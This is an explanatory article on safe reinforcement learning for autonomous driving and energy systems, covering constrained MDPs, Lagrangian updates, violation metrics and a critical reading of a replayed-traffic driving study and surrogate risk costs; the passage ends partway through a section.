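# Safe reinforcement learning in autonomous driving and energy systems: how cost constraints are set and how violations are measured

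## Constrained reinforcement learning: rewards, costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A designer defines a score and lets a program act, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, which measures harm or danger, and aims for the highest score possible while keeping that number within a limit. Researchers have applied it to cars that must not hit anything, power grids whose voltage must stay within a narrow band, and buildings that must not overheat.

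At each step, the controller receives a *state* (such as the car's speed and the distance to its neighbours), picks an *action* (such as how hard to brake) and receives a *reward*, which is a number. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and is now usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a single drive or a day of running a building. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. It usually *discounts* future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

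### The trouble with a single reward

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something dangerous happens is the obvious way to make such a controller careful, but it can fail. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, even after the fines.

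Suppose, for illustration, that a driving policy earns a reward of 10 per trip and receives a fixed penalty for each collision. Careful driving completes four trips an hour and never crashes, so it scores 40. Reckless driving completes six trips an hour and averages 0.2 collisions. With a penalty of 50, the reckless policy scores 60 − 10 = 50, which is higher than the careful policy. With a penalty of 150, it scores only 30. The two policies score the same at a penalty of 100. If the reward per trip rises to 15, that break-even penalty rises to 150, so a designer who had chosen 120 would now get a reckless car without changing anything related to safety. The right penalty depends on the rest of the problem because it determines how many extra trips offset a collision.

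In a real task, nobody knows these figures beforehand. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Safety Gym, point out that a designer cannot convert a safety requirement into the correct penalty and check it before training. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, while one that is too large may prevent the controller from learning anything. They also object that even a penalty that eventually yields a safe policy does not guarantee safety during training.

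More recent experiments show how much the usable range varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied eight fixed penalty weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, to trained models in five simulated tasks. The models still earned more than 75% of the reward they earned with no penalty at weights up to 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

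The alternative is to fix the outcome and let the algorithm find the exchange rate. The standard mathematical form for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) Alongside the reward r, every step now produces a *cost* c, a separate number that records unsafe behaviour. The problem is then:

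**maximise J_R(π) over policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d**

Here J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] is the expected discounted reward under policy π, J_C(π) is the same sum with costs in place of rewards, and d is the *budget*, the largest accumulated cost the designer will accept. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. A cost can be binary (1 when a limit is crossed and 0 otherwise) or a physical quantity measured in units such as metres or volts.

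Because J_C discounts future costs, a budget on it does not translate directly into a number of crashes. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 adds only about 0.05 to J_C. Ray and colleagues avoid this by adding up undiscounted costs over a fixed episode length. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, lists both the discounted constraint and a variant that limits the average cost per step.

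The constraint also contains an E, for expectation, so it limits only the average over many runs, and an optimal policy can exploit this. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) recounts Altman's result that the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random. In the taxi example, suppose the budget is 0.1 collisions an hour and the taxi can drive only carefully or recklessly. Choosing between the two by coin toss every hour averages exactly 0.1 collisions an hour and earns 50, the most any policy within the budget can earn, though passengers would probably not choose it.

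According to Ray and colleagues, safety requirements tend to saturate, meaning that once a system is within its limit, reducing the cost further brings no useful gain in safety. A cost budget captures this, whereas an agent trained with a fixed penalty keeps giving up reward to reduce the cost further. Someone still has to write the cost function for a CMDP, and Ray and colleagues take seriously the criticism that this merely moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from one function to another.

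### Limits on the average, at each step and in every run

An expected-cost budget is the most common form of constraint in this field, but also the weakest in use. Wachi, Shen and Sui distinguish seven forms in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The most important differences are between three forms.

- An *expected-cost budget* limits the average accumulated cost: J_C ≤ d.
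- An *every-step limit* applies at each moment t separately. In its milder version the average cost at step t, taken over many runs, must stay below a threshold: E[c_t] ≤ ξ_t for every t. A safe hour can no longer make up for an unsafe minute, though a safe run can still make up for an unsafe one.
- *Zero probability of violation* removes that last allowance as well. The cost must stay below the threshold at every step with probability 1, so no run that the policy could produce may cross the limit.

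Kushwaha and colleagues treat the last two as the same constraint, a hard limit that applies at every step of every run. This is also what engineers usually mean by a limit. The paper's examples are a minimum distance to other vehicles and a voltage band.

Take a car that must keep at least 10 metres from the vehicle ahead. The cost is 1 for each step with a smaller gap and 0 otherwise, there is no discount, and the budget is 1 per episode. Suppose the policy produces one of two episodes, each half of the time:

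| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode A, gap in metres | 20 | 18 | 17 | 19 | 0 |
| Episode B, gap in metres | 15 | 9 | 8 | 12 | 2 |

The average episode cost is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1, so the policy meets its budget. It breaks the 10-metre limit at steps 2 and 3 of episode B, which occurs half of the time, so the probability of a violation is 50% rather than zero. The milder every-step constraint, which limits the average cost at each step, is stricter than the budget but looser than a ban on all violations. The average cost at step 2 is 0.5, so the policy would pass with a threshold of 0.5 per step and fail with a lower one.

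The forms are related, however. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the chance of an episode containing any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. With 0/1 costs and no discount, a budget of 0.01 therefore guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation. The inequality gives no useful bound for budgets of 1 or more. Ray and colleagues set a budget of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a policy can satisfy their constraint and still do something unsafe in every episode.

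A budget on total cost that must hold in every run, not only on average, can be converted into a limit at each step. The controller tracks the remaining budget as part of its state, and the cost of each step may not exceed what is left. A car with a budget of 2 that has used 1 may incur at most 1 more. Wachi and colleagues suggest that limits at each step are easier to handle, both in theory and in experiments. Requiring safety with probability 1 usually lowers the reward.

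### Ways of enforcing a limit

With a **fixed penalty**, the designer picks a weight, trains the algorithm on reward minus weight times cost, and then checks whether the average cost is below the budget. If it isn't, the designer picks another weight and trains again. Some weight can give the right answer, but finding it takes a lot of computation. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tried 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight simulated tasks and compared the results with automatic methods. The whole study took 2,480 training runs.

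**Lagrangian method.** Here the algorithm adjusts the weight during training. In terms of the formula above, it looks for the policy that maximises J_R − weight × (J_C − d), while the weight moves in the opposite direction to make violations unprofitable. The documentation of OmniSafe, an open-source software library, describes the procedure in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and averages their cost. It changes the policy a little to improve the penalised reward, with a cap on how far the new policy may move from the old one. Then it updates the weight:

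**new weight = max(0, weight + step size × (J_C − d))**

With a budget of 25, a starting weight of 0.50 and a step size of 0.01, three updates could go like this:

1. The episodes cost 60 on average. The excess is 35, so the weight rises to 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.85.
2. The policy has become more careful and the average cost is 40. The weight rises to 0.85 + 0.15 = 1.00.
3. The average cost is now 15, which is 10 under budget. The weight falls to 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90.

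The max(0, …) stops the weight from going negative, which would amount to a bonus for danger.

In this example, the weight keeps rising for as long as the cost exceeds the budget, so it peaks just as the policy becomes safe enough. The policy then becomes too cautious, the weight falls, and the cost can exceed the budget again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), traced violations during training to these oscillations. In control terms, the standard update reacts only to accumulated error, so they added a term for the current excess and another for how quickly the cost is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller for the weight that includes the standard and PID updates as special cases, and reports less oscillation in simulation.

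The refinements may not help in every task. Spoor and colleagues compared the standard update with the 2020 one and found no consistent winner. In a task where a simulated robot drives to a series of goals past hazards, with a budget of 10, the standard update ended at an average cost of 9.1 and the 2020 update at 27.5. In a box-pushing task with a budget of 25, the 2020 update ended at 20.4 and the standard one at 25.4. They set the rate-of-change term to zero, so the comparison does not test the full 2020 method. The standard update also depends on its settings. According to OmniSafe, a large starting weight or step size tends to reduce reward, and a small one tends to allow violations.

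The weight can also vary by state. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues train a second network to set it for highway driving in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2023). Ideally, the weight is zero where the car is safe, finite at the edge of the safe region, and unbounded where no safe action remains. This brings the Lagrangian method closer to a limit that applies at every step.

Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced **constrained policy optimisation** in 2017. At each update, the algorithm uses recent episodes to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It considers only policies close to the current one, where these estimates should be reliable, and chooses the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost stays within the budget. It recalculates the penalty on cost at each update instead of adjusting it gradually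 from one update to the next.

In theory, constrained policy optimisation keeps the policy within its budget throughout training, but it mostly failed to do so in the 2019 experiments of Ray and colleagues. It exceeded the budget by an average of 0.59 across 18 simulated tasks, on a scale where a standard algorithm without constraints scores 1. Two Lagrangian methods exceeded it by only 0.03 and 0.02. Ray and colleagues attributed the failure of constrained policy optimisation to errors in the estimates. However, the Lagrangian methods had lower returns, at 0.24 and 0.33 on the same kind of scale, compared with 0.78 for constrained policy optimisation.

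The methods so far change what the policy learns. A **safety filter**, also called a shield or safety layer, instead checks each action the policy proposes before the machine carries it out. The filter uses a rule or a model of the system to check whether the action would break a limit. If it would, the filter replaces it, often with the nearest action that passes the check. For example, a car's policy might propose accelerating. If the filter predicts that this would reduce the gap to 8 metres at the next step, and that is below the limit, the car brakes instead.

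A filter can work from the first step of training, when the policy is still close to random, so it is well suited to limits that must hold at every step. However, its protection depends on how accurate its predictions are. Ray and colleagues also caution that choosing the "nearest" safe action can be sensitive to how the designer has scaled the actions, since the scaling decides whether a bit of steering counts as a smaller change than a bit of braking.

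In *offline reinforcement learning*, the algorithm learns without interacting with the system. It uses a record of past states, actions, rewards and costs to estimate the reward and cost of a new policy, then chooses a policy with a high estimated reward and an estimated cost within the budget. Wachi and colleagues call such training inherently safe because it requires no exploratory actions on the real system, but they add the condition that there must be enough data. The record covers only what earlier controllers did, so estimates for situations they never reached are guesses. Any mistakes show up only once the new policy takes control.

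### Three basic measures

The *mean episode cost* is the average total cost per episode under a given policy. It is the undiscounted version of J_C, and authors compare it with the budget. In the two-episode example, it is 1.

The *share of episodes with a violation* is the fraction of runs in which the policy crosses the physical or legal limit at least once. In the example it is 50%. Sets of episodes with the same mean cost can have very different shares. If each of 100 episodes has one unsafe step, the mean cost is 1 and the share is 100%. If one episode has 100 unsafe steps and the other 99 have none, the mean cost is still 1, but the share is 1%. When violations are rare, estimating either figure reliably takes many episodes.

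The *total cost over training* is the sum of all costs incurred during training. Ray and colleagues divide it by the number of steps to get a cost rate, which makes training runs of different lengths roughly comparable. Their budget is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a run that meets the budget on average throughout training has a cost rate of 0.025. Their simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so at this rate each would take 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run that alternates between very safe and very unsafe policies can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

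### Where the learning takes place

Whether those 250,000 steps matter depends on where they happen. In a simulator, a collision only uses some computing time, so the total cost over training mostly indicates how a method would behave if somebody used it on a real machine. The numbers that matter for people are those of the finished policy, and they hold only as far as the simulator resembles the road or the grid. An algorithm that learns from recorded operation causes no violations during training, although the records may well contain some that happened under earlier controllers.

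On a live system, every unit of cost is a real event, such as a near miss, an overloaded line or a hot room. This is a problem for methods that learn only from experience because, as Ray and colleagues observe, they have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim for safety during training from those that aim for it only afterwards. Most algorithms that work with accumulated costs aim for a policy that is safe once training has converged. Those that offer safety guarantees during training typically rely on limits at each step. An engineer who wants to train on equipment in service would have to start from these or train elsewhere first.

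## Collisions and road departures in replayed traffic

MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator, includes a set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In these tasks, the simulator places traffic and obstacles on randomly generated roads and assigns a cost when the car hits something. According to *Environments*, part of MetaDrive's documentation, the episode continues after a crash.

*SafeRL-Kit* (2022) compared safe learning methods on driving tasks where the aim was zero violations. The methods included a safety layer, a Lagrangian method that can reuse data from earlier policies, and a new penalty method. In 2023, Zuxin Liu and colleagues released datasets for offline safe reinforcement learning, some of them from MetaDrive tasks.

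Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ScenarioNet*, converted recordings from several driving datasets into scenarios that MetaDrive can replay. They tested policies on recorded traffic from nuPlan, a dataset for testing driving software. Policies trained only on generated roads reached their destination less often than policies trained on recordings. The policies trained on generated roads had not learned to drive fast and often ran out of time.

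*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) applies constrained algorithms to recorded traffic. It uses 5,000 training scenarios and 1,000 separate validation scenarios from each of nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The learning car replaces the car that made the recording. It receives 120 lidar-like distances to obstacles, 12 distances to the edge of the drivable area, its speed and steering, and ten points along the route ahead. It outputs acceleration and steering.

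Five algorithms were trained for 3.84 million steps each, with four random seeds. Three appeared in the previous section: constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard Lagrangian method (PPO-Lagrangian) and the 2020 Lagrangian update (TRPO-PID). The other two are OnCRPO, which alternates between improving reward and reducing cost, and P3O, which penalises estimated cost above the budget.

### The reward and the cost

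At each step the reward is the distance travelled along the route, minus a penalty for pointing the wrong way and a penalty for distance from the lane centre, which stops growing at 2 metres. All three terms have a weight of 1. Reaching the destination adds 10, and an episode that ends in any other way loses 5. Collisions do not appear in the per-step reward. They belong to the cost, which at each step is:

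**cost = 2 × (collision with a vehicle or pedestrian) + 2 × (car outside the drivable area)**

Each bracket is 1 if the event is happening and 0 if not, so the cost of a step is 0, 2 or 4. This is an *indicator cost*, which is a fixed amount whenever a limit is crossed, so a scraped bumper and a fatal impact receive the same cost.

MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes different defaults for the simulator. Each event has a cost of 1, and the code counts at most one event per step. The documentation also lists a cost for hitting a person, but the cost function printed below it checks only for road departures and collisions with vehicles or objects. Anyone relying on the defaults should check whether hitting a pedestrian incurs a cost.

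"Leaving the road" can also mean two things. In MetaDrive's environment for recorded traffic, a car has left the road when it is too far from the recorded path, by default more than 4 metres. Keswani and Bhattacharyya define it as leaving the drivable area. Their results fit that definition, because the recorded car leaves the road in 2% of the Waymo scenarios, which would be very unlikely if departures were measured from its own path.

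### When an episode ends, and what the budget was

Keswani and Bhattacharyya do not state whether an episode ends at the first violation, which affects how to interpret the mean cost. If it does, no episode can cost more than 4, and the mean cost is roughly twice the share of episodes with a violation. If the episode continues, the cost accumulates with each step in violation. MetaDrive's default step lasts 0.1 seconds, so a car that spends one second off the road incurs a cost of 20, the same as ten collisions that each last one step.

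The published numbers indicate that episodes continue after a violation. PPO-Lagrangian has a mean cost of 2.03 on the Waymo data, with a standard deviation of 8.03. Some episodes must have cost more than 4, because costs between 0 and 4 cannot have a standard deviation above 2. CPO reached the destination in 88% of Waymo scenarios and left the road in 16%. These total 104%, so the car must have left the road and still arrived in at least about 4% of scenarios.

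The second check is useful because at least one of the standard deviations must be wrong. For one policy, the share of scenarios with a road departure is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.68, but a yes-or-no outcome cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5.

ScenarioNet, from which they adapted the task, also lets an episode continue after a crash. Li and colleagues end the episode only when the car arrives, strays 2.5 metres from the recorded path or runs out of time.

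Keswani and Bhattacharyya also don't give a value for the budget, which appears in the constraint only as a symbol. With the budget of 25 that Ray and colleagues used in Safety Gym, every policy in the study would comply easily and the constraint would barely affect training. With a budget of 1, every learned policy would exceed it on the dataset it was trained on. The results therefore show which policy had the lower cost, but not whether any policy met its constraint.

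### Predicting the steps to the next violation

The main purpose of the study is to test an addition to these algorithms that Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, had developed on other tasks. It is a second neural network that estimates how soon the car will violate a limit. Training it takes four steps:

1. The current policy drives through a scenario, and the algorithm records every state and cost.
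2. The algorithm works backwards from the end. A state with a positive cost gets the label 0, and any other state gets the number of steps until the next violation, up to a maximum of 60.
3. It groups the labels in pairs, which gives 30 bins. The network learns to output a probability for each bin.
4. The policy receives these 30 probabilities along with its normal observation.

Suppose a car leaves the road at step 100. The state at step 90 is 10 steps before the departure, so its label is 10 and it goes into the sixth bin. The state at step 30 is 70 steps before the departure, so its label is capped at 60 and it goes into the last bin, which also holds states with no violation ahead. At 0.1 seconds per step, the network predicts violations up to about six seconds ahead.

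The labels depend on which policy is driving, since a careless policy reaches a violation sooner from the same position. Mani and colleagues therefore discard samples from older policies. The predictor adds no new information because it uses only the observations the policy already receives, but it may help the policy learn faster by highlighting what matters in them. It doesn't change the cost or block any action, whereas the surrogate costs in the next section penalize the policy for warning signs of a violation.

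Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that each prediction takes 52 milliseconds, which they call minimal, but that is about half of a 0.1-second step.

### What the results show

The table gives results for three of the five algorithms, first without the predictor and then with it. Each algorithm's results are for the dataset that algorithm was trained on. The rows for recorded driving come from replaying the original car's movements.

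| Data | Driver | Mean cost | Share leaving the road | Share reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Recorded driving | 0.16 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Waymo | PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 0.20 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.90 |
| Waymo | TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.36 → 0.12 | 0.67 → 0.92 |
| Waymo | P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 0.12 → 0.09 | 0.89 → 0.93 |
| nuPlan | Recorded driving | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
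| nuPlan | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.57 → 1.15 | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.72 → 0.66 |
| nuPlan | TRPO-PID | 2.49 → 5.17 | 0.48 → 0.20 | 0.52 → 0.71 |
| nuPlan | P3O | 3.24 → 2.75 | 0.14 → 0.08 | 0.78 → 0.85 |

Even the recorded driving has a cost above zero, so it would fail a requirement of no violations. Li and colleagues partly explain this for nuPlan, where the recording cars in Boston sometimes left the drivable area to get around cones or barriers. Their Waymo scenarios contain no cones or barriers, so the recorded driving's cost of 0.16 there must have another cause, perhaps errors in the map. The lowest mean cost of a learned policy on the Waymo data is 1.15, about seven times that of the recorded driving.

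The predictor lowers the mean cost in seven of the ten comparisons (five algorithms on two datasets). P3O is the only algorithm that improves on cost, road departures and arrivals on both datasets. On the Waymo data, the standard deviations of the learned policies' costs are mostly two to four times the mean, which suggests that many scenarios have zero cost and a few have a very high cost. A few scenarios can therefore shift the mean, and a later section covers how to report that uncertainty.

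### Lower cost with more road departures

With the predictor, PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost on nuPlan falls by about a quarter, but the car leaves the road in more than twice as many scenarios and reaches its destination less often.

The predictor can lower the mean cost while raising the share of scenarios with a road departure, because the cost counts steps and the share counts scenarios. Without the predictor, a mean cost of 1.57 over 1,000 scenarios adds up to 1,570, or 785 charges of 2, and the car left the road in 90 scenarios. With the predictor, there were 575 charges and 210 scenarios with a departure. If all the charges were for being off the road, departures lasted an average of about 8.7 steps without the predictor and 2.7 with it, so the car would be leaving the road more often but returning sooner.

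Alternatively, the predictor may have reduced collisions by enough to outweigh the extra departures. The published measures do not include a collision rate, so this can't be checked. This matters a lot because clipping a kerb more often but hitting fewer people would be a good trade. The cost function treats collisions and departures alike, so the algorithm can trade one for the other.

With TRPO-PID on nuPlan, by contrast, mean cost doubles while the share of scenarios with a road departure falls from 0.48 to 0.20. Mean cost and road departures move in opposite directions in five of the ten comparisons, so a change in one is not a reliable guide to the change in the other.

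On nuPlan, PPO-Lagrangian with the predictor leaves the road in 21% of scenarios, the highest share among the five algorithms with the predictor. This weakens Keswani and Bhattacharyya's recommendation to use it in safety-critical settings, which they base on its consistently lowering cost. It does lower the mean cost.

They compare policies scenario by scenario with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and report an effect size of r = 0.85 for the rise in PPO-Lagrangian's arrival rate on the Waymo data from 0.81 to 0.90. Their formula divides the test statistic by the square root of the sample size, which they give as 1,000 pairs. If each scenario is either a success or a failure, a net gain of 90 successes in 1,000 cannot produce an r above 0.30. A value of 0.85 is possible if the sample contains only the scenarios whose outcome changed, but r then measures how consistently the outcomes changed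 in one direction and can be high even when the overall change is small.

### Unfamiliar traffic and noisy sensors

Each policy was also tested on the dataset it had not seen. PPO-Lagrangian trained on nuPlan and tested on Waymo traffic had a mean cost of 3.49 without the predictor and 1.45 with it, a reduction of 58%. But the policy with the predictor completed only 37% of the route on average, compared with 73% without it, so it had fewer chances to hit anything. Dividing mean cost by mean route completion gives 4.8 without the predictor and 3.9 with it, a reduction of about 18%. This correction is crude, but it shows how much of the apparent gain may come from driving less.

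A policy can have a high success rate and still drive unsafely, because a car that hits something and drives on can still count as a success. OnCRPO, trained on nuPlan and tested on Waymo traffic without the predictor, reached the destination in 90% of scenarios but had the highest mean cost of any policy in that test, at 7.61. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest this algorithm for users who prioritize success rates.

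The researchers found that policies trained on Waymo traffic generally coped better with nuPlan than policies trained on nuPlan did with Waymo. They attribute this to greater variety in the Waymo scenarios, which have more vehicles (85 on average, compared with 52), longer routes and more intersections. But the nuPlan scenarios have nearly twice as many pedestrians (22, compared with 12), and with only two datasets it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

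The predictor's benefit is clearer in the noise test. The researchers added random errors to the lidar readings of Waymo-trained policies and ran 500 scenarios at each noise level. CPO's mean cost rose from about 2 to over 10 even at fairly low noise levels, while CPO with the predictor stayed below 3 at every level.

To find out why, Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared the policies' steering and acceleration commands with and without noise. An error of 10% of the sensor's range, or 5 metres, made plain CPO's commands vary widely, and the predictor greatly reduced this variation. At 1%, or half a metre, the predictor made little difference. The test used only Gaussian noise, and they acknowledge that more realistic sensor faults remain to be tested. Fog, for instance, may hide a whole group of obstacles at once.

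### What replayed traffic cannot show

A recording shows what other road users did around the original car, not how they would have responded if the learning car had braked earlier or taken a different line. MetaDrive gives an example in which the learning car stops and the replayed car behind drives into it. A real driver would probably have braked, so the crash is an artefact of the replay, but it can still add to the cost.

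Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe their background traffic as reactive. In Li and colleagues' version of the task, only vehicles behind the learning car react, by slowing down when something blocks their path, and the others follow their recordings. If Keswani and Bhattacharyya kept this arrangement, an oncoming car would not slow down when the policy turned across its path, and a pedestrian would not step back. The count would then include some collisions that real drivers and pedestrians would have avoided. The test also can't show whether a hesitant or erratic policy would confuse other drivers and cause accidents among them.

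The simulator also computes obstacle distances from recorded positions, so a camera that fails to recognise a cyclist never enters the test.

Dangerous situations are also rare in ordinary recordings. One response is to construct them deliberately, as in SafeBench, a 2022 test platform that Li and colleagues describe as mainly providing safety-critical scenarios. Capturing them through replay alone would require far more driving than this study has. Waymo routes in its training set average 130 metres, so 1,000 scenarios of that length cover about 130 kilometres. A type of crash that happens once every 10,000 kilometres would probably not appear in that distance.

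## Costs that register danger before a crash

The collision cost in the replayed-traffic study stays at zero until the car hits something, when it is too late to prevent the crash. A car sliding towards a parked lorry with no room left to stop has the same cost as a car on an empty road.

An algorithm can still learn from a cost that is nonzero only at a crash, because it estimates future costs and can trace a crash back to the actions before it. But it needs examples of crashes, and these become rarer as the policy gets safer. Suppose a policy crashes once in 1,000 episodes of 200 steps each, so that one step in 200,000 has a cost. If the algorithm learns from random batches of 256 recorded steps, it samples a crash about once in 780 batches.

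Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, give sparse cost signals as the main reason constrained methods often fail to reach zero violations. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, had this problem even with a cost that measures risk and not only crashes. The cost was close to zero for most of training, with occasional spikes, so they made the algorithm revisit the steps where its predictions of reward or cost had been most wrong.

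A *surrogate cost* penalizes the policy for signs of danger, so the algorithm can learn from near misses as well as crashes.

### States from which the car can still escape

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a car on a slippery road that must steer around a stationary obstacle and return to its lane without skidding. The friction coefficient is 0.3, roughly that of packed snow, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) needs about 38 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the obstacle, the car can avoid a collision only by steering. A little closer, even steering can't prevent a collision, but a collision cost would still be zero because the car hasn't hit anything yet.

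Their method starts from a margin h, which describes the current moment and is negative when the car is safe. It is roughly the larger of two numbers, one for the gap between car and obstacle and one for the stability of the chassis, so a car that clears the obstacle in a spin doesn't count as safe. From h they define a second quantity:

**V = the largest h over the coming seconds, given the best possible driving and the worst possible disturbances**

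If V is zero or negative, some sequence of actions keeps the car clear and stable; otherwise, none does. Jiang and colleagues call the states with V ≤ 0 the motion safety set. The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory used to find which states lead inevitably to failure. Exact solvers do this on a grid of states, but the state here has six variables, so a grid with 100 values for each would have a trillion cells.

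Jiang and colleagues therefore estimate V from recorded driving:

1. Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a production car, at various speeds and distances from the obstacle.
2. The researchers calculated h for every recorded moment. Mirroring and shifting the recordings gave them about 4.4 million transitions, and about 35% of the trajectories end in a collision.
3. One neural network learns the value of each action in each state. Its training target is (1 − γ)h + γ × max(h, V of the next state), with γ = 0.99. This is close to the larger of the present margin and the future one, so danger at the end of a run works its way back to earlier states.
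4. A second network learns V from the first. Errors count four times as much when the recorded action was safer than the current estimate of V as when it was riskier, which pulls V towards the best driving in the data.

Suppose two runs pass through the same state with h = −0.6. In one, the car brakes too late and slides into the obstacle, and h reaches 0.2. In the other, the car steers early, and h never rises above −0.1. The crash was avoidable, so V should be close to −0.1.

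The learned set probably includes some states that the definition would exclude. The training target uses the next state that actually followed, not the worst one that could have. The factor γ also reduces the effect of distant danger on V. If h is −0.5 until an unavoidable violation with h = 0.2, the formula gives a negative V to any state more than 33 steps before the violation. The drivers could also brake as well as steer, whereas the policy only steers while a separate controller holds the speed, so the set may include states from which the policy can't avoid a violation.

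### From the safe set to a cost and a budget

The cost at each step is V divided by a constant ε, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. For example, with ε = 0.2, a V of −0.1 gives a cost of 0, a V of 0.05 gives 0.25, and any V of 0.2 or more gives 1. The cost grows with the severity of the danger, up to that limit. It becomes positive only when the car no longer has a way out, so it gives no warning before then.

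The budget for the discounted sum of costs is 1.0, again with a discount factor of 0.99. A single step at full cost at the start of an episode uses it up. Later steps count for less, and a collision ends the episode, so a policy that incurred full cost for four steps around step 150 and then crashed would be within budget. The reward also includes a fixed penalty for collisions, which discourages this. A Lagrangian method with the 2020 update enforces the budget.

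Jiang and colleagues compared this design with two variants. One replaces V in the cost with the present margin h, so the cost stays at about zero until the car touches the obstacle or loses stability. The other keeps V but uses the standard Lagrangian update. The results are averages over ten random seeds in simulation:

| Cost and update | No collision | Reached the target beyond the obstacle | Highest V |
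|---|---|---|---|
| V, 2020 update | 100% | 100% | −0.019 |
| h, 2020 update | 100% | 70% | −0.001 |
| V, standard update | 100% | 90% | −0.017 |

None of the three policies hit the obstacle. The forward-looking cost helped afterwards, when the other policies sometimes left the road or turned too far off course. If each seed contributed one run, the gap between 70% and 100% is three runs, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Comparing policies by their highest V favours those trained on V, so it is weak evidence of safety.

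The researchers then put the policy in the real car, with electronic stability control switched off, and compared it with a conventional planner that follows a collision-free path. In this single comparison, on one prepared surface at about 15 metres per second, both avoided the obstacle. The learned policy steered more gently, with a peak steering angle of 5.0 degrees instead of 11.3 and half the peak rate of turn.

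### Time to collision and safe following distance

Simpler warning signs don't have to be learned. *Time to collision* is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and path. For a car following another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car that is 40 metres behind and 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the rear car isn't gaining on the front one, the time is infinite. A designer can set the cost to 1 whenever the time to collision falls below, say, 2 seconds.

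*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* is a set of formal driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Its following distance assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately:

**d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B**

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking it applies afterwards, and B is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

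If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 second and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the rear car covers 31 metres while responding and another 128 while braking. The front car stops in about 56 metres. The safe distance is therefore 31 + 128 − 56 = 103 metres. It depends heavily on the assumptions, falling to 60 metres with b = 6.

If the rear car follows at 20 metres and both cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite and a cost based on it is zero, even though the gap is less than a fifth of the safe distance. If the front car then brakes at full force and the rear car brakes equally hard one second later, they collide about three seconds after the front car began braking. The opposite can happen at low speed. A car moving at 5 metres per second towards a stationary one 15 metres away has a time to collision of 3 seconds,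 below a 4-second limit, even though the gap is larger than the safe distance of 12 metres.

Li and Okhrin describe a similar case, in which time to collision failed to register danger near a cyclist. A policy they trained without a risk cost steered slightly away from the cyclist ahead, which made the time to collision infinite. It then began to overtake on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, leaving very little room.

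### Risk predicted by a model of traffic

Hu and colleagues begin with an indicator cost of 1 for a collision and 1 for running a red light, and train a group of neural networks to predict it. The first prediction uses only the current state and the car's action. A second stage takes that prediction as an input and revises it, which is meant to capture how drivers respond to what they expect of one another. This is the game-theoretic part. The program predicts several steps ahead, and fewer when it is uncertain. The surrogate is:

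**risk = 0.9 × predicted cost + 0.1 × uncertainty**

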